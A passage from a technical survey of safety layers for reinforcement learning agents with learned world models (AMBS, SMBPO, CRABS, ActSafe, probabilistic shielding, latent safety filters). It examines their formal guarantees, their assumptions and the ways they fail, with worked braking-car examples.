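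An error of 0.0015 per step is a severe requirement. When the noise in the environment is Gaussian and the model knows its size, the 2024 condition means that the predicted mean must lie within 0.3% of one standard deviation of the true mean, in every state. For environments with finitely many states, Goodall and Belardinelli calculate how much experience is enough to meet such a limit. The agent must have tried each action that its policy is at all likely to choose

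|S|²/α² · log(2|A||S|/δ)

times in a given state, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. In a grid where only four next states are possible, 4 can replace |S|. With four actions, α = 0.0015 and δ = 0.01, this still comes to about 57 million tries per action. The Atari agents trained for 10 million steps in total.

Goodall and Belardinelli point out that the model may need this accuracy only in states that matter for safety. This is plausible, but the designer would have to know which states those are.

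The argument also extends to images. If the compressed state keeps everything relevant from past observations, the model's error about the underlying state cannot exceed its error about the compressed state. DreamerV3's training reduces an error of the latter kind, which is a reason to use such a model. But the theorem needs a limit on the error in every state, and training only reduces the average error on recorded data.

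### Gaps in the AMBS guarantee

AMBS simulates only the first 15 of its 30 steps and uses safety critics to estimate the cost of the rest. The sampling bounds apply to the share of rollouts that contain a violation, not to a critic's average cost, so Goodall and Belardinelli add the condition that the critics are accurate. Even an accurate average can hide a substantial risk, such as the 50% chance of a late violation in the earlier example. A designer could avoid the problem by dropping the critics and setting n = 15, which would also double the permitted error per step to 0.003, but the check would then miss accidents more than 15 steps away.

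After a veto, safety depends on the backup policy, which the 2024 paper assumes has converged. The other components also start untrained, so few guarantees hold early in training.

Finally, the bound applies to one decision at a time. An agent that always took the maximum permitted risk, 10% in every 30 steps, would have a 3% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation.

### Assuming the worst next state

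Thomas and colleagues state their assumption about the model without probabilities. In their theory, the environment is deterministic and the model predicts a set T̂(s, a) of possible next states. The model is calibrated if this set contains the true next state for every state and action. The agent then values each action by the worst state in the set:

Q̲(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min_{s′ ∈ T̂(s, a)} max_{a′} Q̲(s′, a′).

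Here r includes the penalty that SMBPO gives in unsafe states. Each update shrinks any error by a factor of γ, so the equation has exactly one solution. This solution never exceeds the true optimal value, because the minimum is taken over a set that always includes the true next state.

By the theorem, if some action in state s has a pessimistic value of at least r_min/(1 − γ), then the action with the highest pessimistic value is safe. SMBPO's penalty is large enough to push the true value of every unsafe action below r_min/(1 − γ). The chosen action's true value is at least its pessimistic value, which is at least r_min/(1 − γ), so the action cannot be unsafe.

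For example, let rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that r_min/(1 − γ) is 0, and let γ be 0.99. Suppose an action earns 0.5 and the model allows two next states, a safe one worth 20 and an irrecoverable one worth −9. The pessimistic value is 0.5 + 0.99 × (−9) = −8.4, which is below 0, so the theorem does not certify the action, even if the safe state would actually follow.

The condition on the value is easy to check while the agent is running. If no action reaches the threshold, the theorem does not apply in that state, and the designer can program the agent to stop or hand over control. Calibration is much harder to check. Thomas and colleagues expect that far from the recorded data, the sets would have to be so large that no action would qualify, but they consider it plausible that some action qualifies in the recorded states.

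In practice, SMBPO averages over the ensemble. In the example above, averaging the two outcomes gives 0.5 + 0.99 × 5.5 = 5.9, so an action that may be fatal gets a value above the threshold. The set that Thomas and colleagues suggest consists of the ensemble members' mean predictions, and a few points in a continuous space will almost never include the exact next state. To satisfy the definition, the designer would have to put a margin around each point and justify its size.

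### CRABS: a region the agent never leaves

Luo and Ma, in *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021), aim for no violations at all, including during training. Their method, CRABS, starts from a policy that is safe but may earn almost no reward. It uses calibrated sets of next states, like the theory behind SMBPO, but replaces the value function with a barrier certificate. This is a function h of the state that meets three requirements for a given policy π:

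1. h is at least 0 in the starting state.
2. h is negative in every unsafe state.
3. If h(s) ≥ 0, then h(s′) ≥ 0 for every next state s′ that the model allows after π acts in s.

The proof is by induction. The agent starts in the region where h ≥ 0, each step keeps it there, and the region contains no unsafe states. The agent therefore never reaches an unsafe state, however long the episode is.

The car approaching a wall has a simple certificate. Let d be its distance to the wall and v its speed, both whole numbers. For the policy of always braking, a suitable function is

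h = d − v(v − 1)/2 − 1,

which is at least 0 exactly when the car has room to stop. Each braking step lowers the distance and the stopping distance by the same amount, so h does not change. At a distance of 8 and a speed of 3, h is 4. It stays at 4 after braking, falls to 1 after coasting and drops to −3 after accelerating. The certificate therefore gives the same answers as the recoverability check, with only one step of prediction.

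Uncertainty about the dynamics shrinks the region. Suppose the model allows a moving car to slide up to one unit further than expected at each step. Braking from speed v could then use up v more units, and the certificate becomes

h = d − v(v − 1)/2 − v − 1.

At the same distance and speed, h is now only 1, and coasting makes it negative. The safety layer would therefore veto coasting, which it allowed when the brakes were predictable. As more data narrow the predicted sets, the region can grow again.

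CRABS uses the certificate as a safety layer during exploration. It samples several actions from a noisy version of the certified policy and executes one whose predicted next states all stay inside the safe region. If none qualifies, it executes the certified policy's own action. Unlike Goodall's recovery-based shield, CRABS does not need an engineer to supply the safe region, because it learns one.

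The function h contains a neural network f and has the form

h(s) = 1 − log(1 + exp(f(s) − f(s₀))) − B(s).

The engineer writes B so that it is close to 0 in typical safe states and above 1 in unsafe ones. The logarithm is never negative, so h is always negative in unsafe states. In the starting state s₀ the logarithm equals log 2, so h is about 0.31. The first two requirements therefore hold whatever the network learns.

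Training has to establish the third requirement. An algorithm searches the region for states from which the policy might leave it, and training adjusts h to remove them. A second round of the same search constrains the policy while it learns to earn more reward. Another term in the training loss encourages each new region to include the previous one.

Two steps in this procedure do not guarantee what the theorem requires. The search only samples candidate states, so it may miss a counterexample. Luo and Ma also approximate the calibrated sets with a few points, the mean predictions of an ensemble, as Thomas and colleagues suggest. Luo and Ma call this a heuristic and note that nobody yet knows how to obtain a model with guaranteed calibration, especially when the data change during training.

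CRABS nevertheless had no safety violations in its experiments. Luo and Ma ran it four times on each of four tasks, which involved balancing or swinging a pole and had two to four state variables. In three of the tasks, the agent had to operate close to the safety limit to earn high rewards. The comparison methods had dozens to hundreds of violations, although two of them also received 40,000 steps of earlier data containing unsafe examples. SAC, a standard algorithm, earned higher rewards than CRABS in two tasks.

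Luo and Ma also tried a hand-designed region. It met the first two requirements but not necessarily the third, and agents restricted to it had many violations and low rewards. Luo and Ma chose small tasks because learning an accurate model of a larger system takes much more data.

### ActSafe: a cost limit in every episode

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) proves a guarantee for every episode of training, but its notion of safety is weaker than that of CRABS, which guarantees that no state on the path is unsafe. In *ACTSAFE*, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected total cost of every policy that the agent runs stays within a budget d. If a collision costs 1 and ends the episode, a budget of 0.1 permits a collision in one episode out of ten on average.

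ActSafe restricts whole policies and does not check single actions. After each episode it updates a model that gives a mean prediction μ(s, a) and an uncertainty σ(s, a) for each state variable. Any dynamics that stay within βσ of the mean everywhere count as plausible. The agent may run a policy if its expected cost is within the budget under all plausible dynamics:

max_f J_c(π, f) ≤ d.

If the true dynamics are among the plausible ones, the real cost cannot exceed this maximum. Thomas and colleagues use the same step in their theory, but with a set of next states instead of a set of possible dynamics.

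The guarantee depends on the true dynamics staying within these limits in all states throughout training. Work by As and colleagues shows that a Gaussian process can provide such limits if the dynamics are smooth in the way its similarity function implies and their complexity is below a known bound. They also assume Gaussian noise of constant size, for simplicity. A designer who underestimates the complexity may choose too small a β, and the true dynamics may then fall outside the plausible set without warning.

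At the start, ActSafe has so little data that it could certify hardly any policy as safe, so it needs an initial set of policies already known to respect the budget. As and colleagues suggest taking these from a simulator or from recorded demonstrations. In the first stage of training, the agent runs whichever permitted policy would visit the states where the model is most uncertain. The new data narrow the range of plausible dynamics, which allows more policies to be certified. The second stage maximises reward within this larger set. An agent that pursued only reward might never gather the data needed to certify a better policy outside the initial set.

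The theorem also gives a number of episodes after which the agent's reward is within a chosen tolerance of the best that this expansion can reach. That number grows at least with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 64 or more. The result shows that learning will finish, but it is of little use for planning an experiment. The exact algorithm is hard to implement for continuous states and actions, according to As and colleagues, who test a simplified version.

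With Gaussian process models, this version explored a pendulum and a cart-pole task for ten episodes each without incurring any cost. A variant that used only the mean prediction did incur costs. This comparison isolates the effect of planning for the worst plausible dynamics. Such planning also lowered the final reward.

For tasks with camera images, ActSafe replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of recurrent world models, and the proof does not apply to these models. To train them, the agent first collects 200,000 steps without any safety penalty. After this warm-up, ActSafe violated the cost limit much less than the comparison methods, over ten runs per task, and earned slightly less reward than one of them. The warm-up was under 5% of the data, but a proof of safety throughout training would have to cover it.

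### Error bounds from counts

In environments with finitely many states, counting outcomes can replace assumptions about smoothness. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the engineer knows which next states are possible after each action, but not how likely they are. The system estimates these probabilities from how often each outcome occurs as the agent explores.

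The simplest version estimates a single number for each transition:

(w + c − 1) / (kw + N − k),

where N is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state, c is how often the given next state followed, k is the number of possible next states, and w is a weight chosen in advance. Suppose an action has two possible outcomes, one of them an accident, and ten tries have produced no accident. With w = 1 the estimated risk is 0, while with w = 2 it is 1/12, or about 8%. A single estimate cannot show how little data it rests on.

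Another version calculates an interval for each transition probability. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of each estimate, and dividing the permitted failure probability δ among all the transitions makes every interval correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 possible transitions and δ = 1%, each interval extends about 25 percentage points on either side of the estimate after 100 tries, and 2.5 points after 10,000. The intervals define a set of possible environments, and the verification program PRISM calculates the lowest and highest probability of staying safe across that set.

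A robust shield judges an action by the highest risk in its estimated range, while an optimistic shield uses the lowest. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the robust shield blocks it and the optimistic shield allows it. Only the robust shield has a guarantee. If the true environment lies within the intervals, then after any action that meets the limit, there is at least one way to continue that keeps the risk below the limit for the next h steps.

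A robust shield can block so many actions that the agent never collects the data needed to narrow the intervals. The optimistic shield permits more exploration, but it also allows actions whose risk may turn out to be too high.

Even the robust guarantee has gaps. To keep the computation manageable, the shield does not track the risk the agent has already taken, so a single run can use up the permitted risk repeatedly. If the agent reaches a state where no action meets the limit, the shield allows every action that is nearly as safe as the best one available. When data are scarce, all the actions may look equally bad in the worst case, and the shield then allows them all. The 1 − δ probability that the intervals are correct applies to a single calculation, so a system that recomputes the shield throughout training has to divide δ among the updates for the guarantee to cover all of training.

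A related design collects all the data first and then computes one robust shield. This avoids repeated updates but leaves data collection unshielded, which is the main reason *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* gives for learning the shield during exploration.

Knowing which transitions are possible is a weaker requirement than knowing their probabilities, and it is reasonable for a board game or a warehouse grid. But if the engineer leaves an outcome off the list, it has probability zero in every environment that the intervals allow, and counting more transitions will not correct this.

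### Verifying a learned formula

In continuous state spaces, the agent almost never visits the same state twice, so counting does not work. VELM, a 2024 system by Wang and Zhu, instead learns the dynamics as symbolic formulas. These allow reachability analysis, which calculates a region containing every state reachable from a given starting region. If the calculated region contains no unsafe states, the result covers all trajectories from the starting region, while sampled rollouts cover only some of them. VELM's safety layer keeps exploration within the states that pass this analysis.

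A proof about the formula applies to the real system only if the formula is exact or the analysis includes a valid bound on its error. That bound also has to come from data or from assumptions about the dynamics.

### Can the assumptions be checked?

Testing can partly confirm that a model is calibrated. If the predicted sets contain the true next state in all of 3,000 independent test transitions, an engineer can be 95% confident that they miss less than 0.1% of transitions from the same distribution. Conformal prediction, which UNISafe uses to set its uncertainty threshold, also relies on data from the same distribution. The theorems, however, require limits that hold in every relevant state, including states that a new policy visits for the first time.

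| Method | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Can the assumptions be checked in practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMBS, true dynamics | Independent rollouts from the real dynamics | Estimated risk within 9 points, with probability 99.95% | Yes, if an exact simulator exists |
| AMBS, learned model | One-step error of at most 0.0015 in every state; accurate critics beyond step 15 | Estimated risk within 9 points, with probability at least 75% | Not for image-based tasks; in small grids, only with tens of millions of tries per action |
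| SMBPO theory | Deterministic environment; predicted sets always contain the next state; violations follow irrecoverable states within a known time | The chosen action is safe wherever some action reaches the value threshold | The threshold can be checked at run time, the predicted sets only on test data |
| CRABS | Safe initial policy; predicted sets always contain the next state; a valid certificate | No unsafe state, for any length of time | The initial policy can be tested; the search for counterexamples can refute a certificate but not prove it |
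| ActSafe | Initial policies within the budget; smooth dynamics of known complexity | Expected cost within the budget in every episode, with probability at least 1 − δ | The initial policies can be tested; the complexity bound needs prior knowledge |
| Adaptive probabilistic shielding, robust version | Finitely many states; a complete list of possible transitions | An allowed action that meets the limit leaves a way to keep the risk below it for h steps, with probability at least 1 − δ | Often, in games and other designed environments; the intervals follow from the counts |
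| VELM | The learned formula matches the real dynamics, or its error has a valid bound | Exploration stays within states verified as safe | A program can verify the formula's consequences, but only data can test its match with reality |

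## How these safety layers fail, and the remedies tried

A safety layer that relies on a learned dynamics model can fail for several unrelated reasons. The model may predict the wrong outcome, or its compressed state may omit relevant information. The training data may contain too few dangerous examples, the danger labels may be wrong, or the environment may have changed since training. A remedy for one of these problems often doesn't help with the others.

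### Imagined safety

The most dangerous mistake is to predict an escape that does not exist. In the earlier example, accelerating leaves a car 4 units from a wall at speed 4, and each braking step lowers its speed by 1. Suppose the learned model predicts that each braking step lowers the speed by 2, perhaps because its training data came from a road with better grip.

| | Speed after each braking step | Distance to the wall |
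|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 2, 0 | 2, 2 (stops) |
| Real | 3, 2 | 1, −1 (crash) |

The safety layer allows the acceleration because the car appears able to stop 2 units from the wall. Extra rollouts would repeat the same error. Checking again at the next time step doesn't help either. After one braking step the layer could detect that the car is closer and faster than predicted, but the car then needs 3 units to stop and has only 1. The model's error grows with speed. From speed 8, it predicts a stopping distance of 12 units, while the real one is 28.

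World models that work on images can make stranger errors, such as predicting that the simulated car will jump out of a forbidden region that was absent from the model's training data. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Biased Dreams*. They trained recurrent world models on four simulated robot tasks and ran 50-step rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar starting states. They then executed the same actions in the true simulator and compared body positions.

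Position error grew during rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, disagreement among ensemble members began high, as it should, but soon fell to the level seen from familiar states. The rollouts seemed to drift back to regions that the training data covered well, where the members agreed on a predicted state that no longer matched reality. A similar task used an ensemble that predicted joint angles and positions directly. Its rollouts from unfamiliar states became unstable, but its uncertainty stayed high, which at least gives a safety layer a warning.

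The evidence for the drift consists of two-dimensional plots, which Berger and colleagues call observations, not definitive findings. The mismatch between error and uncertainty is better supported, since it appeared in averages over five training runs per task. It matters most for methods that use uncertainty estimates from late in a long rollout. UNISafe counts an uncertain transition as a failure. This gives it some protection, because its safety value reflects the worst moment of a rollout even if the uncertainty later falls. It has no protection against a series of small errors that each stay below its threshold.

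### Filling the gaps in the data

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue that such errors come mainly from thin data and less from the design of the model. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and found three kinds of error:

- The compression can replace an unfamiliar scene with a familiar one. An unseen maze, for example, came out with the walls of a maze from the training data.
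- The predicted future can be nearly the same whatever the agent does. A safety layer could then recognise a dangerous scene but not pick the action that avoids the danger.
- A long rollout can contain impossible events, such as a ball returning to play after a point in the game Pong.

Three signals helped to detect these errors without labels. The first is how much the predicted state changes when it is decoded into an image and compressed again. The second is the spread among predictions repeated with different random noise. The third is how much a prediction shifts while the model is still computing it. On about 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had an absolute rank correlation of about 0.8 with the mismatch between the predicted and real video.

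The remedy is to collect data where the signals are high. Hansen and Wang simulated candidate trajectories in the model and executed the one with the highest predicted error. On ten new tasks, 50 trajectories per task raised the average score from 0.28 to 0.33, compared with 0.36 for the same amount of data from experts or human players. Data from random actions lowered the score to 0.23. These scores come from three episodes per task, so small differences are unreliable.

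This remedy is risky because it sends the agent where the model is least reliable, which is where a cautious safety layer would not let it go. Hansen and Wang worked entirely in simulators, where a crash does no real damage. On a real machine, an engineer would have to limit the search to regions where a failure is tolerable.

*MEND* (2026) describes two less compute-intensive repairs for models that represent an image as a grid of patches. The system identifies suspicious patches in a prediction and either moves them towards valid-looking states immediately or saves the case for later retraining. Immediate correction is risky in safety applications because a more plausible prediction isn't necessarily more accurate. For example, the car that jumped out of the forbidden region ended up in a valid-looking state.

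### Compounding error and exploitation

Prediction errors accumulate over a rollout. Suppose every step adds an error of 0.01 and the dynamics enlarge the existing error by 10%. After t steps the total is

0.01 · (1.1ᵗ − 1) / 0.1,

which is 0.32 after 15 steps and 1.64 after 30. Doubling the horizon makes the error five times as large. Without the enlargement, it would only double. Unstable systems such as a balancing robot enlarge errors, while a car rolling to a stop mostly does not. The usual remedy is a short rollout with a safety critic for the distant future, as in AMBS, although the critic then brings its own errors.

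Optimisation makes model errors more dangerous, because a search for the best predicted outcome favours actions that the model wrongly rates as good. *Towards Safe World Models*, the survey by Xiaoma Wang and colleagues, lists this as one way prediction errors lead to unsafe decisions. Suppose every available action has a true safety value of −0.5, so all of them are dangerous, and the learned values have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. Any one action then has about a 5% chance of looking safe. The chance that at least one looks safe is 39% among 10 candidates and over 99% among 100. A layer that draws random actions until one passes would always execute a dangerous action, after about 21 draws on average.

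Real errors are less independent than this, since similar actions tend to have similar errors. But training a policy inside a model performs the same kind of search over many thousands of updates. This may be why an imitation policy in the block-pulling task failed more often with the filter without uncertainty than with no filter. Berger and colleagues also found that their world models overestimated rewards in rollouts without real observations, which would push a policy towards the errors.

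Pessimism is the main defence against model errors that make unsafe actions look safe. A system can judge an action by the worst outcome any of its models predicts, or treat uncertain transitions as failures. Both methods also veto some safe actions, and neither helps when all the models share the same error.

### Measuring the error while the robot runs

A robot does get direct evidence about its model, because it can compare each prediction with what its sensors report a moment later. *When World Models Lie*, by John Cao and Somil Bansal, describes a filter built on this comparison. It adapts a latent safety filter, which has a learned safety value V for compressed states. At each time step it does the following:

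1. It compresses the current camera images into a state z and measures the distance e between z and the state predicted one step earlier.
2. It adds e to a list of recent errors and calculates a radius q that should cover most of them.
3. It predicts the state that would follow the proposed action and searches all states within the radius for the lowest safety value.
4. It executes the proposed action if this lowest value is above a threshold. Otherwise the backup policy acts.

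The radius is small while the model predicts well, so the filter rarely interferes. When the errors grow, the radius grows too, so the filter considers a wider range of outcomes and intervenes sooner. At the start, when few errors have been recorded, the filter uses the largest permitted radius.

A method called adaptive conformal inference sets the radius. The designer chooses a target share α of steps at which the error may exceed the radius, such as 20%. The method keeps a working share αₜ and updates it after every step:

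αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.04 and a success raises it by 0.01. A lower αₜ gives a larger radius. The two changes balance when one step in five is a miss, which is the target.

Cao and Bansal cap the radius, because a very large one would include compressed states that match no real situation. They set the cap using held-out trajectories, much as UNISafe sets its threshold. Over T steps, the share of errors larger than the radius is then at most

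α + α_traj + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (Tλ),

with probability at least 1 − α_cal. Here α_traj and α_cal are the tolerances used in setting the cap.

This guarantee is weak in practice. With the settings for a simulated robot arm, the limit is 30% plus 17/T, where T is the number of steps. For 100 steps that is 47%, with 95% probability. With the settings for a real arm that acts 15 times a second, the limit for a ten-second run is 56%, with 75% probability. The theorem limits only prediction errors, and one badly timed error may be enough to cause an accident. It also assumes that new trajectories resemble the held-out ones. Cao and Bansal point out that the filter can break this assumption, because its recovery manoeuvres may be missing from the held-out data.

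The experiments are better evidence for the method. In the first, a world model was trained on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car, then tested with an added slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The predictions of UNISafe's ensemble stayed close together until the car hit the obstacle, because the images resembled the training data and every member had learned the old speed. A filter called ACoFi, which becomes stricter when its safety values differ from their training targets, also failed because both came from the same wrong model and remained consistent. The measured prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the zone, and the new filter steered away in time.

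In the second experiment, a simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. The new filter had the fewest failures when the model's only errors were those left over from training. Cao and Bansal then introduced larger errors by delaying the camera images or changing the model's time step. Their filter still completed the most attempts, while UNISafe had fewer failures but often stalled because it classified so many states as unfamiliar.

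In the third experiment, a real robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The experiment replayed recorded throws, half of which had originally missed. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, the new filter rescued twice as many failed throws as the best older filter. Recorded throws cannot adapt to the filter's corrections, so this test does not show how well a robot would finish its task after an intervention. Searching for the worst nearby state raises the computing time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step, which is within the arm's 67-millisecond limit.

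The method can react only to errors that have already appeared. In the braking example, it would detect the weak brakes only after the car had started to brake, when a crash was unavoidable. One gentle braking step at a distance of 8 and a speed of 3 would have revealed the problem safely, because the model predicts that the speed will fall to 1 but it actually falls to 2. An agent that brakes only when it has to would not expose this error in time.

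### When safe and unsafe situations look the same

Prediction errors also don't help when the compressed state leaves out the danger. If a safe and an unsafe situation have the same compressed state, a filter that receives only that state must treat them alike, however well it is trained. For example, if one compressed state covers 95 safe situations and 5 unsafe ones, the filter can either veto all 100 and make 95 false vetoes, or allow all 100 and miss 5 dangers.

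*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, by Johannes Mootz, Mani Amani and Reza Akhavian, quantifies this observation. They group recorded transitions into cells with similar codes and similar actions. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If a filter makes one decision per cell and catches every recorded unsafe transition, it must also veto all the safe transitions that share a cell with an unsafe one. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe transitions that such a filter can veto.

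They tested three designs in a simulated U-shaped maze, where a planner steered a ball to a goal and a block stood in a random place. The system received two camera images and the ball's position and velocity. The block appeared only in the images. The data were 3,000 episodes of random actions, and each action was five pushes in a row. An action counted as unsafe if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. The ball also braked after a veto.

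The designs use the safety labels to train the world model, a separate safety encoder, or a classifier on a finished world model. Mootz and colleagues set every filter's threshold so that it should miss 2% of unsafe actions. For reference, they also built a filter that uses the true positions of the ball and the block.

| Filter | Overlap | Safe actions vetoed | Unsafe actions missed, block only | Goals reached | Episodes with wall contact | Episodes with block contact |
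|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Classifier on world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Labels in world model training | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% | 6% | 1% |
| True positions | – | 26% | – | 74% | 3% | 0% |

With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, and wall contacts fell from nearly half of episodes to 7%. Wall contacts were even rarer with the other two filters, partly because those filters stopped the ball before it reached either the goal or the wall in more than 60% of episodes.

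The ordinary world model's code contained almost no information about the block. Moving the block changed the code by about a hundred-thousandth of the typical distance between unsafe scenes. World models learn to predict their own next code, and leaving out the block makes that task no harder. The classifier on this code still met its 2% target because the target averages over all dangers, and the ball's position is enough to predict contact with a wall. But it missed 15% of the dangers due to the block, which the overall rate alone would not reveal.

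The overlap depends on the size of the cells, and with twice as many cells it fell to about 85% for the ordinary world model and 37% for the safety encoder. A trained classifier can also make finer distinctions than one decision per cell, which is how the first filter vetoed only 30% of safe actions. The safety encoder did better than the classifier that received the true positions, so it probably also arranged the information in a form that a small classifier can use. All these results come from one maze and one world model, and the first two designs were each trained only once.

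The separate encoder requires an extra network and labelled dangers for training. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports that a simpler change can also work. The experiment used 60 encoders for a cart on a track, half of them trained with an added loss that required the code to preserve a safety quantity. This loss reduced the largest difference in safety between states with the same code by more than a factor of ten, and the cart's controller worked as well as before. Adding labels to the world model helped little in the maze, so the benefit seems to depend on the task and on what the extra loss requires.

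All but one of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track, and the model's prediction error did not indicate which ones had lost safety information. The adaptive filter of Cao and Bansal relies on this kind of prediction error. A robot that depends on compressed images therefore needs a separate test of what the compression keeps, for example on pairs of scenes that differ only in an obstacle's position.

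### Dangers the camera cannot see

A safety filter can fail because information it needs never reaches the encoder. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, studied two cooking tasks with a real robot arm. In one, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. A filter trained on ordinary camera images failed to prevent overheating in 85% of trials, while one that also had a thermal camera prevented it in all 20 trials.

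In the other task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might be full of rice or empty. An ordinary camera shows a spill as soon as it happens, but not beforehand. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only model had predicted less than a 20% chance of one. With a touch sensor on the finger, which detects the bottle's weight, this happened only once in 50 trials.

Accuracy can hide the problem when most recorded moments are safe. In the wax task, a classifier using ordinary images was right 87% of the time, and one using thermal images was right 97% of the time. When Kim and colleagues gave safe and unsafe moments equal weight, the figures were 63% and 98%. They also estimated that ordinary images remove 22% of the uncertainty about the label, while thermal images remove 80%.

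The best remedy is to add the missing sensor. Where that is too expensive, Kim and colleagues use it only during training. A world model trained to predict temperature as well as images can learn to estimate heat from visible signs, such as the progress of melting. For the bottle, they make the veto threshold stricter according to how often the model fails to predict a spill. Both measures made the camera-only robot safer and more conservative. For example, a cautious robot that cannot tell full bottles from empty ones has to treat them all as full.

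### A safety layer that blocks its own training data

A safety layer also affects which data its model receives. He and colleagues describe a worst case for latent shielding in which the violation classifier starts out labelling every state unsafe. The shield then blocks exploration, so the agent never collects the data that would correct the classifier, and the error can last indefinitely.

Their remedy is to introduce the shield gradually. In the grid tasks, it was off for the first 10 episodes, on in every third episode until episode 20, every second until episode 30, and always on after that. In the cliff task, it started after 60 short episodes. In general, they suggest switching it on when the violation loss stops falling.

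To test the schedule, He and colleagues compared the first 100 training episodes on the fixed grid with and without it, using five agents for each. Both groups began with about the same reward, and the agents with the schedule then stayed ahead. This shows that shielding too early can slow learning. The comparison covers only reward, so it does not show how many additional violations the delay causes. In the grid tasks, the delay includes 5,000 steps with no protection.

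Srinivasan and colleagues had the same problem with their safety critic. Early in training, it predicted that most actions would fail and rejected many safe ones. They therefore calculated its training targets as if the agent would act without the critic's restrictions, so that the critic could learn about actions it would have blocked.

The robust shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* can cause starvation through caution alone. If an action has a real risk of 1% and the limit is 20%, then with 1,000 possible transitions and 99% confidence, the agent must try the action about 170 times before the upper end of its estimated risk range falls below the limit. Until then, the shield blocks the action whenever another action qualifies, and the agent gets no new data on it while it is blocked. The optimistic shield avoids this problem but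 has no safety guarantee.

### Forgetting what danger looks like

A good safety layer can cause a problem by preventing accidents, because the networks then stop getting new examples of danger while they continue to train on safe ones.

*Trial without Error* (2017) introduced HIRL, the method that Xu and colleagues later used for comparison. A trained blocker stopped an agent's catastrophic actions in Atari games, but the agent never stopped attempting them. Experiments with learning switched off suggested that catastrophic forgetting was the cause. Even in an ordinary agent that had mastered Pong, the probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. Removing the blocker was unsafe because such an agent can look safe in one test and be dangerous a few updates later.

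The usual remedy, which Xu and colleagues use, is to keep unsafe transitions in a separate store and draw from it throughout training. This preserves examples of old dangers without adding new ones. As the agent improves, it reaches higher speeds and new places, where the stored accidents may no longer be relevant. Synthetic unsafe transitions can cover these situations if the model is accurate there.

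Backup policies can also fail in states they rarely encountered in training. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) examined the remaining accidents of an agent that switches between a goal-seeking policy and a pre-trained safety policy. On a cart-pole task, every accident happened while the safety policy was in control. The system had detected the danger but switched too late, and the safety policy had been trained on few similar states. Accidents varied widely with the pre-training, from none in three runs with one safety policy to more than 25 with the worst. Switching earlier would help but would also shrink the area the agent explores, so the suggested remedy is to keep training the safety policy during exploration.

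### Wrong or missing danger labels

A violation classifier learns whatever its labels define as danger. If a labeller misses 30% of violations at random, the classifier learns a probability of 0.7p where the true one is p. An alarm set to go off at 50% then does so only when the true probability exceeds 71%. Giving violations three times the weight, as latent shielding does, lowers this to 36%. Extra weight can therefore compensate for random omissions, but it also causes more false vetoes.

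Calibration cannot compensate for a kind of accident that nobody labels, because it counts only labelled dangers. Suppose a filter misses 2% of labelled dangers, but an unlabelled kind of accident makes up 10% of all dangers and the filter always allows it. The real miss rate is then 0.9 × 2% + 10%, or about 12%.

The encoders and classifiers in the maze study learned from early labels that counted contacts during braking but not during the five pushes before it. Mootz and colleagues corrected the labels before the final tests, in which the calibrated filters missed only about 2% of dangers. Recalibrating on correct labels can therefore compensate for flawed training labels, though the filter probably has to veto more safe actions than one trained on correct labels to reach the same miss rate.

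Labels may also record something slightly different from the actual harm. In the cooking experiments, a spill meant more than five visible grains of rice, and overheating meant a certain brightness in the thermal image. Both definitions are reasonable, but a filter trained on them permits a spill of four grains. Where a mistake would be serious, someone should compare a sample of the labels, including those marked safe, with the actual outcomes.

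### Changed environments

A dynamics model that is accurate when training ends can be wrong a month later because the tyres have worn or the load has changed. The slippery zone also changed the dynamics after training, but ensemble disagreement stayed low, so it could not be used to detect the change.

If the engineer knows what might change, the safety layer can estimate it during operation. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) starts from a safety proof with unknown parameters, and the shield narrows their possible values as measurements arrive. For the car near the wall, the parameter could be braking power, known only to lie between 1 and 2. The shield would use 1 at first and veto the acceleration. If a gentle test of the brakes showed a value of 2, the shield could allow the same action. In the experiments, some agents learned to seek out measurements like this because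 they needed them to complete the task. Unshielded agents reached unsafe states even after training in all but one of the environments. The method covers only changes that the proof's parameters describe, so a proof that allows for weak brakes offers no protection if the wall moves.

Retraining on new data covers a wider range of changes but can make the agent forget what it learned earlier. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) compared methods on tasks that changed over time. Standard safe methods forgot a great deal after each change, while methods designed to prevent forgetting forgot less but committed more safety violations. Safe EWC combines the two approaches, restricting changes to the network weights that mattered for earlier tasks. In one set of tests, it had the lowest safety cost and the second-lowest forgetting, but earned less reward.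 In the hardest environment, the safety constraints kept several methods from learning the tasks reliably.

Attackers can also cause many of these errors by manipulating a world model's training data, its observations or its connections to other parts of the system.
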